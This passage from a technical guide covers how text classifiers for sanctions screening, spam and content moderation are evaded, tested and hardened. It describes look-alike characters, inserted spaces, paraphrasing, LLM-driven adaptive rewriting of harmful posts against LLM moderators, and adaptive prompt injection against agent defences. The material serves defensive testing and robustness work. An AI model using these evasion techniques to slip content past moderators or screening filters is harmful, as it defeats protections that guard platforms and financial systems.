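These results are from 2019, but later classifiers have not solved the problem. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated an earlier study of hate-speech detectors. TextFooler still succeeded in about 92% of attempts against Google's Perspective service and 96% against OpenAI's moderation service, using roughly 430 and 300 queries respectively. Newer searches are stronger. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated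 Adversarial Text*, keep 60 altered versions of a text at a time, combine the more promising ones and add further changes. In their best case, this cut a classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while an older method cut it to 27.6%. But their method changed nearly twice as many words, and many of them were proper nouns and abbreviations. Replacing a proper noun in a news article may change who the story is about.

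### Rewriting that keeps the meaning

A rewriter can drop all the incriminating words. "Prosecutors indicted the contractor for bribery" could become "The contractor will stand trial for paying an official to win the work". The toy classifier has no weight for any of the new words, so the score is −1.0 and the probability 0.27, although an analyst would treat both sentences as serious. A classifier built on a language model should cope better because it can use the whole sentence, but it has also learned from a limited set of examples and may miss some rewordings.

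Creanga and Dinu found rewriting much less effective than look-alike characters. Simplifying the text let 6% of samples past their detector, and translating it into French, then German and back into English let 2% through. These low rates offer a screening team little reassurance, because machines did the rewriting and the detector was designed to recognise machine-made text. In *DecisionRobust*, a benchmark discussed below, plain paraphrasing was also less effective than the deliberate attacks combined. *EvoHarmBench* (2026) revises texts over several rounds to evade content moderation, an approach that matters mainly for testing.

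### When an altered text is still the same text

An attack succeeds only if the altered text is in *A*(*z*), the threat model's set of alterations that still serve the attacker's purpose. Researchers have often checked this with a similarity score alone, which accepts some alterations that fail this condition.

An attack's success rate is a poor measure of the threat if most of the altered texts have lost their original meaning and are useless to an attacker. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that changed the classifiers' decisions for about 97% of texts. When human judges checked a sample of the altered texts, only 7% had kept their original meaning, while 63% had changed meaning and 30% were nonsense. In one, a band that had "stopped being together" had "stopped being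 pants". The 7% figure is probably near the low end, because the sample came from a single dataset and mostly from attacks on a classifier that had been hardened in training, which forces the search into stranger changes.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, proposed four tests for an altered text: whether it keeps the meaning, whether it is grammatical, how many characters it shares with the original, and whether a reader would suspect tampering. They asked people whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning, and the average answer was 3.28 on a scale where 4 meant "agree". When they tightened TextFooler's limits to match human judgement and added a grammar check, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

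*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) reports that up to 93% of TextFooler's altered reviews kept their sentiment, while *BERT is Robust!* (2021) reports that people generally disagreed that the substituted words preserved the meaning. Both can be true, because a hostile review can remain hostile while making a different complaint. In compliance screening, an altered text that passes is a miss only if the correct decision has stayed the same, and that depends on the policy. For example, replacing "indicted" with "accused" keeps an article negative, but a bank that acts on formal charges and not on mere allegations may be right to let the altered version pass.

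*DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on Jev, a model that returns decisions such as "spam" or "not spam" instead of prose. At least one alteration to characters, words or whole sentences changed the decision for 69.7% of the inputs that Jev had got right. The success rate fell to 36.6% when the study counted only altered inputs that two other language models both still answered correctly. For spam text messages, it fell from 81.2% to 64.6% when Jev chose between labels, and from 85.7% to 44.9% when it judged whether a statement was true.

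Checking removes about half of the apparent successes, but the rest still show a serious weakness. The 36.6% may be somewhat too high because Lan and colleagues calculated it before people reviewed the edits. It also applies to an attacker who can see Jev's scores. When they tried the same altered texts on five other models, between 12.5% and 22.5% of inputs yielded a checked success. An attacker who has to practise on a surrogate model should expect results closer to those.

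How natural the altered text must look depends on who will read it. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) argues that an effective attack has to produce text that people find natural as well as correct in meaning. That is true of a fake news article, but less so when the readers are on the attacker's side. Morris and colleagues give the example of people reading an illegally copied PDF, who know that someone has altered the file and don't care. Buyers and sellers of banned goods on a messaging platform can also tolerate very odd spelling.

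### Why name variants are a hard case

Most of these tests do not work for names. A name has no synonyms, and in a word embedding the nearest neighbours of "Karim" are likely to be other men's names, because people use them in similar sentences. A program like TextFooler could therefore replace a listed person's name with a stranger's and count the change as a successful attack. The number of changed characters is no more reliable, as the example of Maria and Mario showed.

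Lan and colleagues' reviewers rejected edits that changed a person or organisation, but allowed spelling errors from which a reader could recover the original. This rule is sensible for ordinary text, but it gives no answer for Kerim Haddad and Karim Haddad, because a reader can't tell from the names alone whether they are the same man. The threat model's test of whether a spelling could appear on a genuine document is more useful here, provided that the document belongs to the listed person.

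A variant spelling of a name isn't enough to show whether someone meant to evade the filter. Passport offices transliterate the same name differently, people move between countries with different spelling conventions, and clerks make typing errors. The Turkish spellings that Huyut's matcher missed, for example, were not attempts to hide. A defender who counted every variant as an attack would overcount attacks, and one who treated variants as signs of deceit would mostly accuse innocent people, many of them from countries that don't use the Latin alphabet. The filter still has to handle these variants, because a miss does the same damage whatever the motive.

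Look-alike characters are easier to judge. A single Cyrillic letter inside an otherwise Latin name is not a recognised spelling, and the machine-readable line of a passport can't contain one. Even so, a clerk who switches between keyboard layouts could type one by accident.

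## Testing a text classifier for evasion

An ordinary accuracy test runs a classifier on a fixed set of examples and counts its mistakes. In an evasion test, a person or program acts as an attacker and alters the examples to get them past the classifier. The tester should set the rules of the test before the first attempt, because small changes to them can make the same classifier look safe or very easy to evade.

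### The order of a test

The test starts with seed cases, which are inputs that the classifier must flag. A bank could use adverse-news articles that analysts escalated, and a platform could use posts that moderators removed. Some of those past decisions may be wrong, so a reviewer should confirm each case under the current policy. The tester then runs the unaltered seeds through the classifier. It will probably miss some, and the tester counts those misses separately because they were not caused by evasion.

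The tester next defines the allowed changes, the set *A*(*z*) in the threat model. For an article, this might be any rewording that still accuses the same person of the same offence. The tester also fixes the number of attempts per seed and the feedback the attacker gets after each one, which could be a decision, a score, a written explanation or nothing. Both should match the threat model. Settings more generous to the attacker are useful as a worst case, provided the tester reports them that way.

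After the attack, people check which altered texts still need flagging. Morris and colleagues ask people whether they agree that the meaning is preserved. They warn against asking how similar two texts are, because readers may call sentences similar when only a few words differ, even if those words reverse the meaning. For *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacks on sentiment and abuse classifiers, five workers rated each of 5,581 altered texts for sentiment or toxicity. The original label still applied in only 61.1% to 73.9% of cases, depending on the attack. One attack had replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic". A screening team could similarly mix altered texts with ordinary cases and ask analysts for a disposition.

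Suppose a test has 200 seeds and the classifier misses 10 of them before they are altered. The attacker alters the other 190 and gets 57 past the classifier, but reviewers find that only 38 of those still need flagging. The attack success rate is therefore 38/190, or 20%. Without the review, it would be 57/190, or 30%. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) calls the corrected figure the "real" attack success rate. The miss rate under attack is (10 + 38)/200, or 24%. Reports should give both rates, because the success rate counts only the misses the attacker causes, while the miss rate also includes those that occur without an attack.

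A large test may need a language model as the reviewer, in which case people must check a sample of its verdicts. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) recommends correcting the attack success rate for the model's precision, which is the share of attacks it labels successful that people confirm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that this correction sharply lowered the success rates of several attack methods.

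### A test in which the attacker adapts

*EvoHarmBench*, built mainly by researchers at Alibaba, is a good model of a test with an adaptive attacker. It starts from 5,002 real posts that got past moderation on Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms before users reported them. They cover pornography, abuse, spam, gambling and fraud, and advertising that steers users elsewhere. Two moderation experts labelled each post and a third checked the labels. Software then sorted the posts into 229 clusters of 5 to 25 posts with similar intent and disguises.

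The attacker works on one cluster at a time. A language model follows a written strategy to rewrite every post in the cluster. The moderator under test, another language model, blocks or passes each rewrite and gives a short reason. A judge compares the rewrite with the original and scores, from 0 to 1, how recognisable the harmful intent still is. The attacking model then uses the decisions, the reasons and the judge's comments to assess whether the rewrites were too plain or too obscure, and proposes a new strategy. It keeps the new strategy only if that strategy scores higher on the same posts. This goes on for twelve rounds.

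The score for a strategy on a cluster of *n* posts is

(1/*n*) × the sum of *b* × *c* over the posts

where *b* is 1 if the rewrite passes and 0 if the moderator blocks it, and *c* is the judge's score for intent. Multiplying the two means that gibberish earns almost nothing, however easily it passes. Suppose three of four rewrites pass, with intent scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. The strategy scores 1.8/4, or 0.45. For the published success rates, a rewrite counts if it passes and its intent score is at least 0.5, so this cluster would have a rate of 50%.

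| Moderator | Original posts missed (%) | Successful rewrites after 12 rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7 | 73.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1 | 73.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5 | 82.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6 | 85.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3 | 86.2 |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3 | 88.8 |
| Average | 38.4 | 80.3 |

The 80.3% average includes posts that the moderators missed before any rewriting, so it is closer to a miss rate under attack than to an attack success rate. The attack still caused most of the misses. Even if every post missed before rewriting was also missed afterward, the attacker got at least 68% of the initially blocked posts through.

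Much of the increase came in the early rounds. Abuse was the hardest category to disguise, with an average success rate of 62.5%, compared with 91.7% for pornography. In a cluster of posts promoting gambling platforms, the moderators caught every original post, so a test on the originals alone would have given them a perfect score, but they missed 85.7% of the final rewrites.

Small models did worse. The researchers tested three, each in its original form and after fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). The attacker's success rate averaged 91.2% across the six versions. The fine-tuning used 5,000 posts from a live moderation platform, half of them harmful. It cut the attacker's success rate from 92.2% to 89.1% on one model, but the rate rose slightly on the other two, from 91.2% to 91.4% and from 90.6% to 92.5%. Those training posts did not come from the attack itself, so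 the result does not rule out that training on adaptive rewrites could help.

The researchers also compared the judge with human reviewers. They sampled 520 final rewrites, half of which the judge had scored at 0.5 or above, and kept the 438 that had passed moderation. Reviewers recognised harmful intent in 83.8% of the rewrites the judge had accepted and 77% of those it had rejected, so the judge's decisions only weakly predicted whether reviewers would recognise harmful intent.

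The judge in *EvoHarmBench* rejected many rewrites that people understood and accepted some that people did not find harmful. The paper treats its success rates as conservative lower bounds because of the wrong rejections, but the wrong acceptances mean that the true rates could be lower. Correcting the 80.3% average for the judge's precision gives about 67%. Wrongly rejected rewrites could add at most 15 points, and only if every unsuccessful rewrite had passed the moderator and failed at the judge. If the sample is typical, the true average is between about 67% and 82%, far above the 38.4% for unaltered posts.

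These rates describe Chinese posts that had already got past one moderation system, so they will not carry over to an average post or another language. The test also left out the account checks and limits on repeated posting that a platform would add, and the attacker read the moderator's reasons, which few real users see. A more realistic attacker might practise on one model and then face another. When the researchers submitted finished rewrites to a moderator that the attacker had not practised on, 48.7% to 55.4% succeeded. The three moderators in that comparison had missed 32% to 37% of the original posts.

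The benchmark contains no innocent posts, so a moderator that blocked everything would score perfectly. Any team that copies the design should add innocent cases and report false alerts alongside the success rate.

### Why a weak attack makes a classifier look strong

A failed attack may mean that the classifier is strong or that the attacker is weak. In *EvoHarmBench*, the usual attacking model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Pro with 73.0% of posts, and a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, succeeded with 39.9%. GPT-5.5 succeeded with only 12.3%, because it refused, gave warnings or wrote harmless text in response to 79% of the requests. Gemini missed 37.1% of the posts before any rewriting. A tester who used GPT-5.5 as the attacker and did not test the unaltered posts would have concluded that Gemini was fairly secure. Some of the gap between attackers may come from the scoring,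 since each attacking model also judged its own output.

The spam study by Hummel and colleagues shows the same problem in a simpler form. Their classifier, a smaller version of BERT called DistilBERT, was right on 98.75% of 558 test messages, but it missed five of the 71 spam messages, or 7%. Their fixed sequence of changes barely affected the scores of most of the altered messages, and no message that the classifier had caught got through. Replacing some letters with digits made the classifier catch one spam message that it had originally missed.

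Hummel and colleagues don't present this as proof of security. The program made the same changes regardless of the classifier's output, so it could not adjust after a failure, and they showed the results for only a few messages. But the contrast with *EvoHarmBench* doesn't isolate the effect of adapting, because the languages, tasks and models also differ.

Their other experiment, on images of handwritten digits, is a cleaner comparison. Two attacks on the same classifier could change each pixel by at most 15% of the full brightness range. One used the gradient to make a single large change, which cut accuracy from 98.63% to 60.20%. The other made 20 small changes and recalculated the gradient each time, which cut accuracy to 32.47%. A tester who ran only the first attack would have reported nearly twice the accuracy that remained under the second.

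A tester can check that an attack works by first running it against a classifier known to be weak. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the real classifier is little evidence that the classifier is robust. Plotting the success rate against the number of attempts also helps. If the curve is still rising when the attempts run out, the final figure reflects the number of attempts allowed as much as the classifier.

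### How many cases are enough

If a classifier misses a share *p* of cases, the chance that it misses none of *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1% and *n* at 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A tester who sees no misses in 300 cases can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about 1%. The upper limit is approximately 3/*n*, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a miss.

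A test that allows no misses often fails good classifiers. A classifier with a true miss rate of 0.5% meets a 1% target, but has only a 22% chance of catching all 300 cases in a 300-case test. With 1,000 cases, the tester can allow four misses and still claim a rate below 1%, and the same classifier passes 44% of the time. With 3,000 cases and 20 allowed misses, it passes about 92% of the time.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent, and altered texts often are not. Suppose the 300 cases are ten spellings each of 30 people's names, and the filter either catches all ten spellings of a name or misses all ten. The test then has only 30 independent results, and the upper limit is about 9.5%. The posts in each *EvoHarmBench* cluster are not independent either, because they share a strategy. When the researchers repeated the attack three times on 20 clusters, the rate for DeepSeek-V2-Lite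 stayed between 81.5% and 83.0%, but over all 229 clusters it was 90.6%. The choice of posts affected the result much more than random variation between runs did.

Even a perfectly sampled test bounds the miss rate only for cases drawn in the same way, and an adaptive attacker doesn't draw cases at random. If every listed person's name has 100 plausible spellings and the filter misses exactly one spelling of each, a test that picks spellings at random will find a miss rate of about 1%, but an attacker who can find the missed spelling will succeed every time. Testing more random spellings would only make the 1% estimate more precise. To measure how often an attacker would succeed, the tester has to search for inputs that the filter misses and report the search's success rate, along with the number of attempts and the feedback allowed.

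### A test set of name variants

A sanctions team needs both kinds of test, because most variant spellings are accidental but a few may be deliberate. It can start by sampling people from the official list, so that errors in a vendor's copy also show up. For each person, it collects spellings that could appear on their genuine documents. Huyut's six name conditions are a reasonable starting point, and record pairs matched by OpenSanctions' analysts can supply real spellings. A good score on those pairs is not evidence of security, because Smith and colleagues left deliberate evasion out of their benchmark.

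Some test names should combine several differences, because a filter might handle each one on its own and still fail on all of them together. In the Bank of Scotland case, according to OFSI, the name in the passport had one changed and one extra character in the forename, no middle name, and another changed character in the surname.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority ran its own screening tests on the firms it supervises. Its *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026) reports that 90% of alerts identified the right party in tests with exact names, and 75% did in tests with slightly altered names. These are shares of alerts, so they may leave out names that raised no alert. Some failures were unrelated to spelling. Titles such as "Dr" lowered scores below the threshold, some systems excluded one-word names or names with digits by default, and some long names exceeded a character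 limit and failed without an alert. To catch such faults, the team should enter test names through the form that clerks use rather than feed them straight to the matcher.

The test set also needs innocent lookalikes, or a filter that flags everyone will score best. Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, a US Federal Reserve staff paper, paired each of 260 organisation names and 429 addresses with an identical string, a close match, a close non-match and an unrelated string. A language model not under test generated the close cases in small batches, and people reviewed them. This method is efficient, but the labels need care. One of the close non-matches for "Havin Bank Limited" is "Haven Banking Co.", which a cautious analyst who had only the name might well escalate. Allen and Hatfield also left out personal names because they have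 many phonetic transliterations, which are the main difficulty in screening a bank's customers.

Before trusting the set, the team should test it with a simple rule whose correct result they already know. Huyut's date rule had already missed two people in the pilot, but Huyut didn't investigate until the full run had produced the misleading result.

Before seeing any scores, the team should write down which results would stop a release. The examples below use a fictional person, Karim Haddad.

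| Test names | Example | Result that should stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Exact names and listed aliases | Karim Haddad | Any miss |
| Awkward formats | Dr Karim Haddad | Any name that the system drops without an alert or an error |
| Single spelling variants, grouped by language | Kerim Haddad | In any group, an upper 95% limit above the agreed miss rate |
| Several changes at once | Kerim Hadad, with no middle name | The same |
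| Innocent lookalikes | Karim Haddadin | More alerts than analysts can review properly |

The test allows no misses on exact names because even Huyut's basic matcher found all of them. Each group needs its own limit because an overall average can hide a high miss rate in one group. The basic matcher would pass a test that allowed 10% misses overall, although it missed 31% of the listed people with Turkish spellings of Arabic names. Separate limits make the test larger because each group must have enough people to measure its own miss rate. Huyut had 200 people in each group, and at that size a group with no misses could still have a true miss rate of up to 1.5%.

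The search for bad spellings needs its own rule for delaying a release. If a tester who has only the attempts and feedback that the threat model gives an attacker finds a spelling that the filter misses and that could appear in a genuine document, the team should fix the cause before release. Adding that one spelling to the list is not enough, because the filter probably misses similar spellings too.

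The FCA considers it good practice to retest after major changes to the list or the system. Each round of fixes fits the filter more closely to the names the team has already seen, so part of the test set should cover people whose names the team has not used for tuning.

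## Making a text classifier harder to evade

A submitted text usually goes through several defences in turn. Software cleans it, one or more classifiers score it, and fixed rules or analysts may check it again. The system then returns an answer, which the sender can use to plan another attempt.

### Cleaning the text

Character normalisation converts different ways of storing the same visible text into a single form before the tokenizer splits it. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical sequence of steps. For example, a page might contain the word "fraud" with a Cyrillic "a", an accent on the "u" and an invisible character before the "d", followed by three spaces.

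1. A look-alike table replaces the Cyrillic letter with a Latin "a".
2. A second table turns curly quotation marks, long dashes and fraction symbols into plain keyboard characters.
3. Unicode decomposition splits the accented "u" into a plain "u" and a separate accent, and the software deletes the accent. Decomposition also turns extra-wide and decorative letters into ordinary ones.
4. The software removes invisible formatting characters, such as the zero-width space.
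5. It reduces each run of spaces to one.

The tokenizer then receives the ordinary word "fraud" and one space.

The look-alike table is needed because decomposition only matches characters that the Unicode standard treats as equivalent. *Data interference* (2025) describes two kinds of equivalence, canonical (an accented letter stored as one character or as two) and compatibility (a decorative letter and its plain form). A Cyrillic "a" and a Latin "a" are not equivalent in either sense. Creanga and Dinu's look-alike attack succeeded 41% of the time when they applied standard Unicode normalisation alone, and 2% of the time when they used a look-alike table.

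A longer table of look-alike characters can do more harm than good. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) compared a table of 47 look-alikes with Unicode's full list, which has 1,861 entries that map to plain Latin characters. The full list reversed more of the attackers' substitutions (98% against 62%), but it also changed 15% of unaltered documents, against 3% for the short table. It made four of nine detectors of AI-written text raise more false alarms, while the short table did not.

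Cleaning the text also protects innocent senders, whose writing can pick up invisible characters from formatting software. One of Shill and Nandi's detectors flagged 98.5% of human-written texts that contained such characters, but 1% of the same texts after cleaning.

An attacker can respond with a character that the table lacks, or with a change that cleaning can't recognise. For example, reducing runs of spaces doesn't remove a single space inside a word. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, found that inserting such spaces cut one phone app's detection of spam from 89.6% to 47.3%. More elaborate cleaners try to rejoin spaced-out letters and convert digits used as letters back into letters. In *Baszta* (2026), a cleaner of this kind reduced the share of decisions changed by six attacks from 8.7% to 3.0%, though its own developers had programmed some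 of the changes it reversed. No cleaner can restore a word that the attacker has replaced with a synonym.

### Where to clean, and where not to

Mady and colleagues tested whether it helps to clean the training text in the same way as incoming text. They used a detector of AI-written text and a benchmark that contains each text in its original form and in versions altered by eleven attacks. The table shows the percentage of AI-written texts the detector caught when it was set to flag 1% of human-written ones.

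| Training text | Incoming text left raw | Incoming text cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 93.8 | 96.6 |
| Cleaned | 79.5 | 94.5 |

Cleaning turned many of the altered training texts back into exact copies of the originals, and the software then deleted the duplicates. In a sample of 1,892 texts, this removed 35.4%, including every text altered with look-alike characters, invisible characters or extra spaces. A detector trained on the remaining texts caught 11% of raw texts with look-alike characters and 1% of those with invisible characters. A detector trained on raw text caught 86% and 74%, respectively. Cleaning the text before giving it to this second detector raised both figures to 97%, the same as for unaltered texts.

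The evidence for cleaning incoming text is strong, but there is much weaker evidence that raw training text still helps once incoming text is clean. The gap is only two points and each figure comes from one training run, while three runs of a single configuration differed by more than ten points. Even so, raw training text gives the detector some protection if the cleaning step fails or misses a character. A screening team should therefore clean every incoming text but keep its original training examples unchanged.

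Names need more caution. Mady and colleagues tested only English and leave open whether the method works for other scripts. In Japanese phonetic script, the surnames Nakajima and Nakashima differ only by a small mark on one character. Step 3 would delete that mark and merge the two names. Step 1 would turn the Russian name Вера (Vera) into the Latin string "Bepa", which matches neither the Russian nor the English spelling on a list. A safer design compares both the original and cleaned names with the list and raises an alert if either matches, though this creates some extra alerts.

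### Training on attacks

Adversarial training teaches the classifier to recognise altered texts. The team attacks its current classifier, has people label the altered texts that got through, adds those texts to the training data and retrains. It then repeats the process on the new classifier. People need to label the texts because some alterations change the meaning, and labelling a harmless text "adverse" would teach the classifier a mistake.

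Retraining the toy news classifier can help it catch evasive articles, but can also make it flag harmless ones. The classifier missed an article in which "kickbacks" and "accused" had replaced "bribery" and "indicted", because the replacements had weights of only +0.4 and +0.2. Suppose retraining raises those weights to +1.6 and +1.2. The article now scores 1.6 + 1.2 − 1.0 = 1.8, and the classifier flags it. But a harmless article that contains "accused" but not "kickbacks" now scores 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2, so the classifier flags that too.

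Salman and colleagues altered a tenth of the spam messages in a training set of text messages, using nine kinds of attack, and retrained a BERT spam classifier on the result. They also trained a second version on only two of the nine kinds, inserted letters and invisible characters. The second version came within 2.3 points of the first against five attacks it had not been trained on, which changed letters, spaces or words. But it caught only 79.7% of messages with look-alike characters, compared with 99.5% for the first version and 41.3% for the classifier before retraining.

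The 99.5% figure overstates the protection from retraining, because Salman and colleagues tested the retrained classifier on altered messages they had generated earlier. They did not run the second round of the loop, which would have meant attacking the retrained classifier itself.

Ordinary accuracy fell only from 99.33% to 98.93%, but false alarms rose from 0.30% to 0.82% of legitimate messages. If 5% of messages are spam, false alarms would make up about 14% of alerts instead of 5%. Other studies disagree about how much ordinary accuracy is lost. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025), training on attacks lowered two classifiers' ordinary accuracy by 6.1 and 10.9 points on one dataset. On another dataset, it raised their accuracy under attack by 45.3 and 58.9 points.

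Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, found no such loss in models that rank search results, but found that training against one kind of attack protects poorly against others. Training on simple character and word changes cut the success rate of those attacks from 94.2% to 75.6%, but the success rate of inserting an unrelated sentence rose slightly, from 21.1% to 23.0%. Training on inserted text cut the success rate of that attack to 0.2% but gave no protection against character and word changes. Training on several kinds of attack together gave the broadest protection, while training on paraphrases helped little.

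Vassilev and colleagues list adversarial training, formal verification and randomised smoothing as the few defences that have remained effective, but warn that adversarial training takes substantial resources. For a screening team, much of this is likely to be analysts' time for labelling. The cleaning step can handle look-alike characters, so it makes sense to spend that time on synonyms and rewritten passages, which cleaning can't undo.

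### Combining different detectors

An attacker facing several detectors at once needs a text that fools all of them. In 2018, Bursztein described Gmail's design as combining a sender reputation system, a large linear classifier, a deep learning classifier and some undisclosed techniques. The reputation system is especially useful because rewriting a message does not improve the sender's record.

The voting rule largely determines how well a combination of classifiers works. Salman and colleagues combined BERT with two simpler classifiers and tested them on spam with look-alikes. The combination caught 83.4% of the spam when one vote was enough to flag a message, 45.4% when a majority was required, and 18.4% when the vote had to be unanimous. Requiring only one vote is the safest rule against evasion, but it also lets through most of the false alarms from each classifier.

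| Detector (one vote is enough to flag) | Look-alike spam caught | False alarms per 10,000 legitimate messages |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 41.3% | 30 |
| BERT trained on all nine attacks | 99.5% | 82 |
| Three detectors | 83.4% | 286 |
| Three, with BERT trained on two other attacks | 88.6% | 294 |
| Seven detectors | 85.0% | 1,136 |

Adding four detectors to the first three caught hardly any more spam and quadrupled the false alarms. Like the first three, the extra detectors read the message text, so they tended to fail on the same messages. Errors overlapped even among the first three. All three missed the same 16.6% of the look-alike spam, whereas independent errors would have put that figure at about 11%. Although Salman and colleagues prefer the combination to adversarial training alone, the version of BERT trained on look-alikes caught more spam than the combination, with far fewer false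 alarms. The combination did beat the version of BERT that had never seen look-alikes, so it is most useful against attacks the team hasn't anticipated. A detector that uses different evidence should add more to it than another text classifier.

### Fixed rules and human review

A fixed rule gives the same result however many harmless words surround the evidence. It works best on the parts of a message that the attacker has to leave unchanged. Salman and colleagues never altered links or phone numbers in their attacks, because a spammer needs the recipient to use them. A platform can check links and phone numbers against a list of known bad ones, which forces the attacker to keep acquiring new ones. For names, a rule could raise an alert for any word that mixes Latin and Cyrillic letters, although some alerts will be caused by typing mistakes.

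Rules can create a lot of work. Huyut's date rule, for example, sent more innocent customers to level 2 than any of the three language models did.

Human review can cover the cases where the classifier is unsure. Suppose the bank sends analysts every article that the toy classifier scores between 0.3 and 0.5. The bribery article with five harmless words added scored 0.38, so an analyst would now see it. A sixth word would lower the score to 0.25, and the article would again pass without review. If 2% of 10,000 daily articles fall in this range, analysts have 200 more to read each day, nearly all of them harmless. A wider range would catch more attacks, but it would also give analysts more to read, and tired analysts would probably clear more alerts by mistake.

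Analysts also need to see what the software changed. They cannot tell a look-alike letter from the real one on screen, so the review page should mark it and show the original text beside the cleaned version.

### What the sender learns

Bursztein advises giving as little feedback as possible, as late as possible, and avoiding detailed error codes and confidence values. In the toy classifier, replacing "bribery" with "kickbacks" lowers the probability from 0.92 to 0.71. An attacker who sees the probability knows the change helped, but one who sees only "flagged" learns nothing until a second change gets the article through.

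Hiding the classifier's score slows an attacker's search for text that will pass, but doesn't prevent it, because some attacks need only the final decision and others let the attacker practise on a surrogate model. Limits on repeated attempts slow the search further. With ten attempts a day per account, an attacker who needs 1,000 attempts would take 100 days with one account, or one day with 100 accounts. Bursztein reports that such limits have helped create a black market in accounts and internet addresses. A platform can make it harder to get around the limits with extra accounts by counting attempts with similar text together, whichever account sends them. The limits can also block legitimate users who retry after a typing error or share an internet address with an attacker.

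Secrecy also conflicts with fairness to customers. A man whose account application fails because he resembles a listed person can't correct the mistake if nobody tells him why he was rejected. But if the bank told Kerim Haddad that his name scored 92 against a threshold of 85, it could show an attacker how different a spelling has to be. The bank could instead ask for a document that shows his full date and place of birth. This helps an innocent customer prove who he is and gives a listed person little help in choosing a spelling. The bank can keep the score and detailed reasons for its reviewers and whoever handles complaints.

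This compromise works less well for content rules, because a user whose post was removed may need to know which passage broke which rule. The platform could give that explanation only after a human reviews an appeal, so that attackers can't collect explanations automatically. Some attackers will still appeal, and some innocent users will wait longer for an answer. How much the organisation may withhold also depends on local law.

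### Testing by someone who knows the defence

A defence can stop every standard attack and still be easy to evade, because those attacks weren't designed to defeat it. Vassilev and colleagues describe one group of researchers who got around 13 published defences by designing an attack for each, and another who bypassed ten methods for detecting altered inputs. Some defences had only hidden the gradients that the usual attacks relied on, leaving the weakness in place. Newer systems have the same problem. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences for AI agents that stopped most fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence.

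The short table in Shill and Nandi's defence converts a Greek look-alike of the capital "I" but not the Cyrillic one. A tester who reads the table can find this gap in minutes and then check whether it matters. An overall detection rate barely reveals it.

The tester should know the cleaning steps, the attacks used in training, the voting rule and the thresholds, and should attack the system with every layer switched on. Real attackers may know much less, but they can keep trying for years, while a tester may have a week. Inside knowledge partly makes up for the shorter time. The team should report this result separately from the result of a test limited to the knowledge and feedback an attacker has under the threat model. If the system holds up only in the limited test, its security depends on keeping the design secret, and the team needs a plan for when someone leaks it.

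## Proving that small edits cannot change a decision

Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no attack within a stated limit can change a classifier's decision, whereas a test can show only that particular attacks failed. For text, the limit is usually a number of edits, called the certified radius. If a classifier flags an article with a certified radius of 3, it also flags every version made by inserting, deleting or replacing up to three words. The guarantee covers changes to the input but not poisoned training data, which needs a different proof.

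### Counting edits

The edit distance between two texts, also called the Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other. "Karim" and "Kerim" are one edit apart. "Abd al-rahman" and "Abdurrahman" are four apart, because the space becomes "u", the next "a" becomes "r", and the "l" and the hyphen are deleted.

Edits can also be counted in words. "Karim Haddad" and "Kerim Haddad" are then one edit apart, as are any two texts that differ in only one word, however many of its letters have changed. Replacing a letter with a look-alike character counts as one edit, while inserting a space into a word counts as two, because one word becomes two.

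A classifier *f* has certified radius *r* at a text *x* if *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ whose edit distance from *x* is at most *r*. A long text has too many such *x*′ to check individually, so researchers look for a proof that covers them all.

### A vote over thinned-out copies

The leading method is randomised deletion, which a group at the University of Melbourne developed for detecting malicious software (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, *RS-Del*, 2023).

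1. Make a copy of the text and delete each word with probability *p*, for example 90%, keeping the rest in order.
2. Have the classifier judge what remains.
3. Repeat this about 1,000 times and take the majority vote as the decision.
4. Make a few thousand fresh copies and use their votes to calculate a lower bound *m* on the winning class's true share.
5. Convert *m* and *p* into a radius.

The classifier has to train on texts with words removed first, or it will classify such texts poorly. The guarantee applies only to the vote's result, so it does not cover a single run of the classifier on the full text.

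Step 4 allows for luck in the sampling. If the classifier flags 3,971 of 4,000 copies, the observed share is 99.3%. The Clopper-Pearson method, a standard statistical technique, gives a lower bound on the true share of about 99.0% with 95% confidence, so *m* is 0.99.

For step 5, suppose the attacker replaces *r* words. Imagine deleting the same positions from the original text and the altered one. With probability *p*^*r*, the deletions remove all the replaced words, which leaves two identical copies that get the same vote. Only the other copies, a share of 1 − *p*^*r*, can change their vote. Even if they all turn against the winning class, its share stays at or above

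*m* − 1 + *p*^*r*

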